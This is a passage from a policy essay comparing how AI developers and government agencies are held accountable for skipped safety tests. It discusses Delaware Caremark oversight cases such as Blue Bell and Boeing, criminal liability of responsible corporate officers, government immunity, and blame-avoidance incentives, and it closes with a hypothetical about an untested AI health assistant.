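| Who can stop the activity? | The chief executive or the board, the same day | An official or minister with the legal power, who may have to give reasons |

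### Profit is easier to measure than safety

Mulgan argues that shareholders can judge a company by its profit, so they leave managers fairly free to choose how to earn it. There is no such measure for the public interest, and people disagree about what it requires, so they insist that officials at least follow fair and open procedures. Goodin, in *Democratic Accountability*, similarly writes that the state is accountable for its actions and the market for its results.

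Safety testing is a procedure, and if a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, the omission doesn't show in its accounts because profit is the same or slightly higher. A company that is very strict with managers who delay a launch can therefore fail to notice that one of them skipped a test. Customers are unlikely to notice either. Mulgan points out that they can take their business elsewhere but have no right to question a company's general policy. The people an AI model harms may never have been customers.

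Some AI developers have a public mission as well as shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of the company, according to Ebrahim (2026), and can appoint and remove its directors, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) says the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

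This protects a director who wants to delay a release against the shareholders' wishes. But somebody has to judge whether the directors served the mission, which is much harder to measure than profit. In a paper described by Governance Intelligence, Fried and Reiter call the people with this authority at OpenAI and Anthropic "self-appointed mission guardians".

A company can also change its mission or give up the legal form that protects that mission. Ebrahim reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation but still claimed that status in court in May 2025.

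### What directors must try to find out

Directors can be liable for failing to learn about a danger. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that Delaware, where about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, requires directors and officers to make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor systems for managing serious risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations. Lawyers call a lawsuit over this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case.

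Directors can breach the duty either by making no attempt to set up a reporting system or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have. In both cases, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not just careless.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker that had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. Managers knew about the tests, but according to the shareholders' complaint, the board did not. The complaint also said the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. Three people died in the outbreak that followed. A lower court dismissed the claim against the directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. The court reasoned that a company that makes only ice cream should at least try to keep its board informed about whether the ice cream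 is safe.

Boeing's shareholders made a similar case after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) found that they had adequately alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the board relied on whatever management chose to report. The judge let most of the claims against the directors proceed, but dismissed those against the officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue them.

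The case ended in a settlement of $237.5 million, and Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety. The money went to Boeing, not the victims' families, because a Caremark claim belongs to the company.

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, but in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The board now discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The directors had received many reports about defects and repairs, but nothing that showed continuing violations of the law or required them to act. The earlier lawsuit had improved the information that reached the directors, but it had not ensured that Boeing built its planes properly.

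The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Boeing's second board than its first. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, and Anthropic's receives quarterly updates on reported breaches of the company's policy. If staff skipped an essential test, the directors would probably have a good defence unless they had seen warnings and ignored them.

Shareholders rarely win claims that a board failed in its oversight. When Meta's leaders settled a $7 billion case one day into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) reported that no shareholder had ever won by arguing that a board had completely failed to oversee a company. The Blue Bell trial finished in March 2026, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors were very likely to win. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*,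 examined every Delaware decision on these claims and concluded that the Caremark doctrine is much more prominent than its legal effect justifies. The doctrine may still make directors more careful, but that is hard to measure.

AI laws could strengthen directors' duty of oversight, because Delaware courts expect more of a board when regulations cover the company's most important risks. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards of companies using self-improving AI already face legal exposure, and compares that exposure with the requirements of California's SB 53. Evidence that a developer's directors knew about a breach of SB 53 and did nothing could help shareholders sue them for much more than the law's maximum fine.

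The duty may be weaker when a contractor makes the mistake. Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) describes a Delaware decision holding that directors must oversee their own company's compliance, not detect wrongdoing at other firms. A board might cite that decision in its defense if a contractor left a test environment open. Shareholders could reply that the developer was responsible for checking the contractor's work.

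### When prosecutors can charge the executive

For a few kinds of danger, US law holds executives criminally liable for violations they did not know about. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. The court did not accept his defence that he had delegated sanitation to dependable staff, though an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence.

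Prosecutors mainly use the doctrine under laws that protect the public from dangers such as contaminated food and unsafe drugs. The state AI laws give prosecutors no similar power over a developer's head of evaluations. Legislators could add such a power, but they would need to specify which tests it covered and give the head of evaluations enough authority to make sure they were done. Otherwise a company could pick someone junior to take the blame.

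### From the official to the voter

In countries such as Australia and the UK, officials answer through their department to a minister, who answers to parliament and the voters. Mulgan calls this chain of ministerial responsibility the most important way the public holds its government to account. Legislative committees, auditors and ombudsmen supplement it with their own inquiries. In the US, agency heads answer to the president, while Congress can question them and have the Government Accountability Office examine their work.

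Ministers are supposed to answer for policy and officials for administration, but Mulgan notes that the boundary is imprecise and that ministers can declare almost anything to be policy. When the UK health department failed to assign the actions from Exercise Alice, a minister could have called this poor administration, and officials could have replied that ministers had given them other priorities. Both might have been partly right, and a committee would have had to work out how much each had contributed.

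Elections are an imprecise way to punish a missed task. Voters choose every few years between parties that also differ on taxes, schools and health care, and the minister responsible may have moved on by then. The prospect of an embarrassing hearing next month probably influences an official more than an election in three years.

Contractors lengthen the chain of accountability. Mulgan (1997), in *Contracting Out and Accountability*, argued that governments that contract out services trade some political accountability for efficiency, because ministers and departments no longer control the work directly. But in *Government Accountability for Outsourced Services*, he also found that governments claim to remain accountable, which he interprets as a refusal to shift blame to contractors. Meta, by contrast, publicly blamed Irregular for its test breach.

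People harmed by a government's mistake may be able to sue, but the law shields many government decisions from lawsuits. People can sue the US government only with its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many negligence claims, but not for claims over decisions that involve policy discretion.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the test data that the law required. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed because an agency has no discretion to skip a mandatory step.

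The government's immunity therefore depends partly on how a safety rule is worded. If a rule only requires an agency to "consider" a test, the government is probably immune when the agency decides not to run it. If the rule requires the agency to complete the test before deployment, the immunity defence is much weaker. The injured person would still have to show that the missing test caused the harm and that a private party would be liable for the same conduct.

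### Why agencies with many goals neglect some of them

Most officials can't earn a large bonus by finishing a safety test, but they can build a reputation that helps them get a better job. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, used this idea to model government agencies with several missions. A simple version works as follows:

1. Outsiders, such as future employers, want to know how talented an official is but can see only results.
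2. Each result depends on talent, effort and luck. Suppose the same talent helps with every task, and talent and luck vary by the same amount.
3. If the official has one task, outsiders attribute half of any unexpected improvement to talent. Doing one point better therefore raises the official's reputation by half a point.
4. If the official has n tasks, doing one point better on one of them raises their reputation by 1/(n + 1) points. That is a third of a point with two tasks and a sixth with five, because each result is only one piece of evidence among several.
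5. The more tasks the official has, the less they gain from extra work on any one of them.

The problem is worse when an agency's mission is "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which goals it is really pursuing. They can't tell whether an official who missed a test was incompetent or had been told to work on something else. A federal chief AI officer who must both promote AI and oversee its safety is in roughly this position, as was the UK health department when it had to prepare for a pandemic while running its ordinary services.

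Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole also found that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise. If an official's only job is to get three safety tests done, few other results can distract from a missing test. But this works only if outsiders can see the results, because an unpublished safety test has little effect on anyone's reputation.

Companies can have the same problem. A developer that promises both profit and safety has at least two goals, and its employees may think a successful launch will help their careers more than a careful test.

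### Arranging duties to avoid blame

Officials may also organise work so that they are hard to blame if something goes wrong. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three kinds of strategy for avoiding blame. The first is presentation, such as arguing that a failure was small or unavoidable. The second is to change who is formally responsible, for example by delegating a risky task, sharing it with partners or moving staff to other jobs. The third is to choose policies that are easy to defend, such as following a fixed procedure instead of using judgement.

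The UK's pandemic board had two co-chairs from different departments. This made blame harder to assign, but that may not have been the purpose, since each department knew things the other didn't. A minister can fix such an arrangement without proving a bad motive. Before anything goes wrong, the minister can ask both co-chairs who would answer for a missed deadline. If each names the other, the minister should choose one.

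Fear of blame can also be useful. An official who expects a hearing may insist on written test results, and a careful record protects both the official and the public. But the official may then put more effort into the record than into the test.

### Are companies sharper and governments more open?

Companies can act quickly, but they are slower to punish senior people than many assume. People often say that companies punish failure quickly, while governments explain it in public. Anthropic did stop all its cyber tests on the day it began reviewing them. But Boeing took the role of chairman from its chief executive seven months after the second crash, and he left the company two months later. TSB's chief executive also stepped down only after customers had lost access to their accounts. Both men left after a disaster the public could see, so their departures are little evidence that a company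 would dismiss someone for skipping a test when doing so caused no harm.

Governments can also remove people quickly. The US government removed Collin Burns as director of its testing centre after four days. A career official who misses a test would usually be much harder to dismiss. This protects officials who report bad news, but it can also leave a minister unable to remove anyone when a test is missed.

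Companies don't reliably keep people in post longer than governments do. OpenAI's heads of Preparedness have changed more often than the leaders of major British defence projects. Long service doesn't guarantee good oversight either. One Boeing director served from 1997 to 2019, yet no board committee was responsible for airplane safety at the time of the first 737 MAX crash.

Governments have more duties to disclose information than companies, but they don't always disclose more. Anthropic revealed that some of its biological-weapons filters had been off for 11 months, while the US testing centre has stopped publishing its evaluations. But Anthropic could end many of its disclosures by changing its own policy, whereas Congress can order a federal agency to answer questions.

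Shareholders have some rights to see a company's records. Boeing shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents before filing their first case, though they asked only after the crashes. Members of the public without shares could not have made the same request.

Companies and governments can both publicly weaken their promises, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause and the US government did with its deadline for AI safeguards. But a company that keeps its safety tasks private can drop one without telling anybody.

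### The same skipped test in a company and an agency

Suppose a developer releases an AI health assistant on September 1, and a US veterans' agency puts a similar assistant on its phone line the same day. Both organisations require a test of whether the assistant can recognise a possible heart attack from a caller's description. In both organisations, the doctors and the engineers each think the other group ran the test.

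On September 8 an engineer at the developer notices the mistake. The chief executive can withdraw the assistant that afternoon and have staff run the test by the end of the week, or leave the assistant running and make the test optional. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on catastrophic risks, so they probably wouldn't require a report in either case. Shareholders would have little to sue over unless the company lost money and the directors had acted in bad faith.

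On the same day, an engineer at the agency notices that nobody ran the test. The agency must stop using the assistant unless its chief AI officer waives the test, perhaps because switching it off would leave thousands of veterans waiting on the phone. The officer would have to explain the waiver to the White House budget office, and the agency would have to publish a summary. A congressional committee could then ask why nobody had run the test, though the official who approved the launch might have left by the hearing.

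If neither engineer notices the mistake, both assistants will still be answering calls in October. The agency has to report on its testing, but the official who fills in the form may repeat the doctors' mistaken belief that the engineers ran the test. The quarterly report to the developer's board may contain the same error.

If a caller then dies because the assistant missed a heart attack, the family could sue either organisation. The developer might face a larger claim and lose sales. The agency could claim immunity, but its own rule requiring staff to complete the test would weaken that defence. In either case, the family's lawyers could probably obtain the internal messages and learn what each person had assumed.

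The developer could copy the agency's rule that every waiver needs written reasons and must go to someone outside the organisation. The agency could let one official move calls to human staff the same day without asking for approval. Neither would find the missing test before September 1 unless someone asked to see the result instead of asking whether a colleague had run it.
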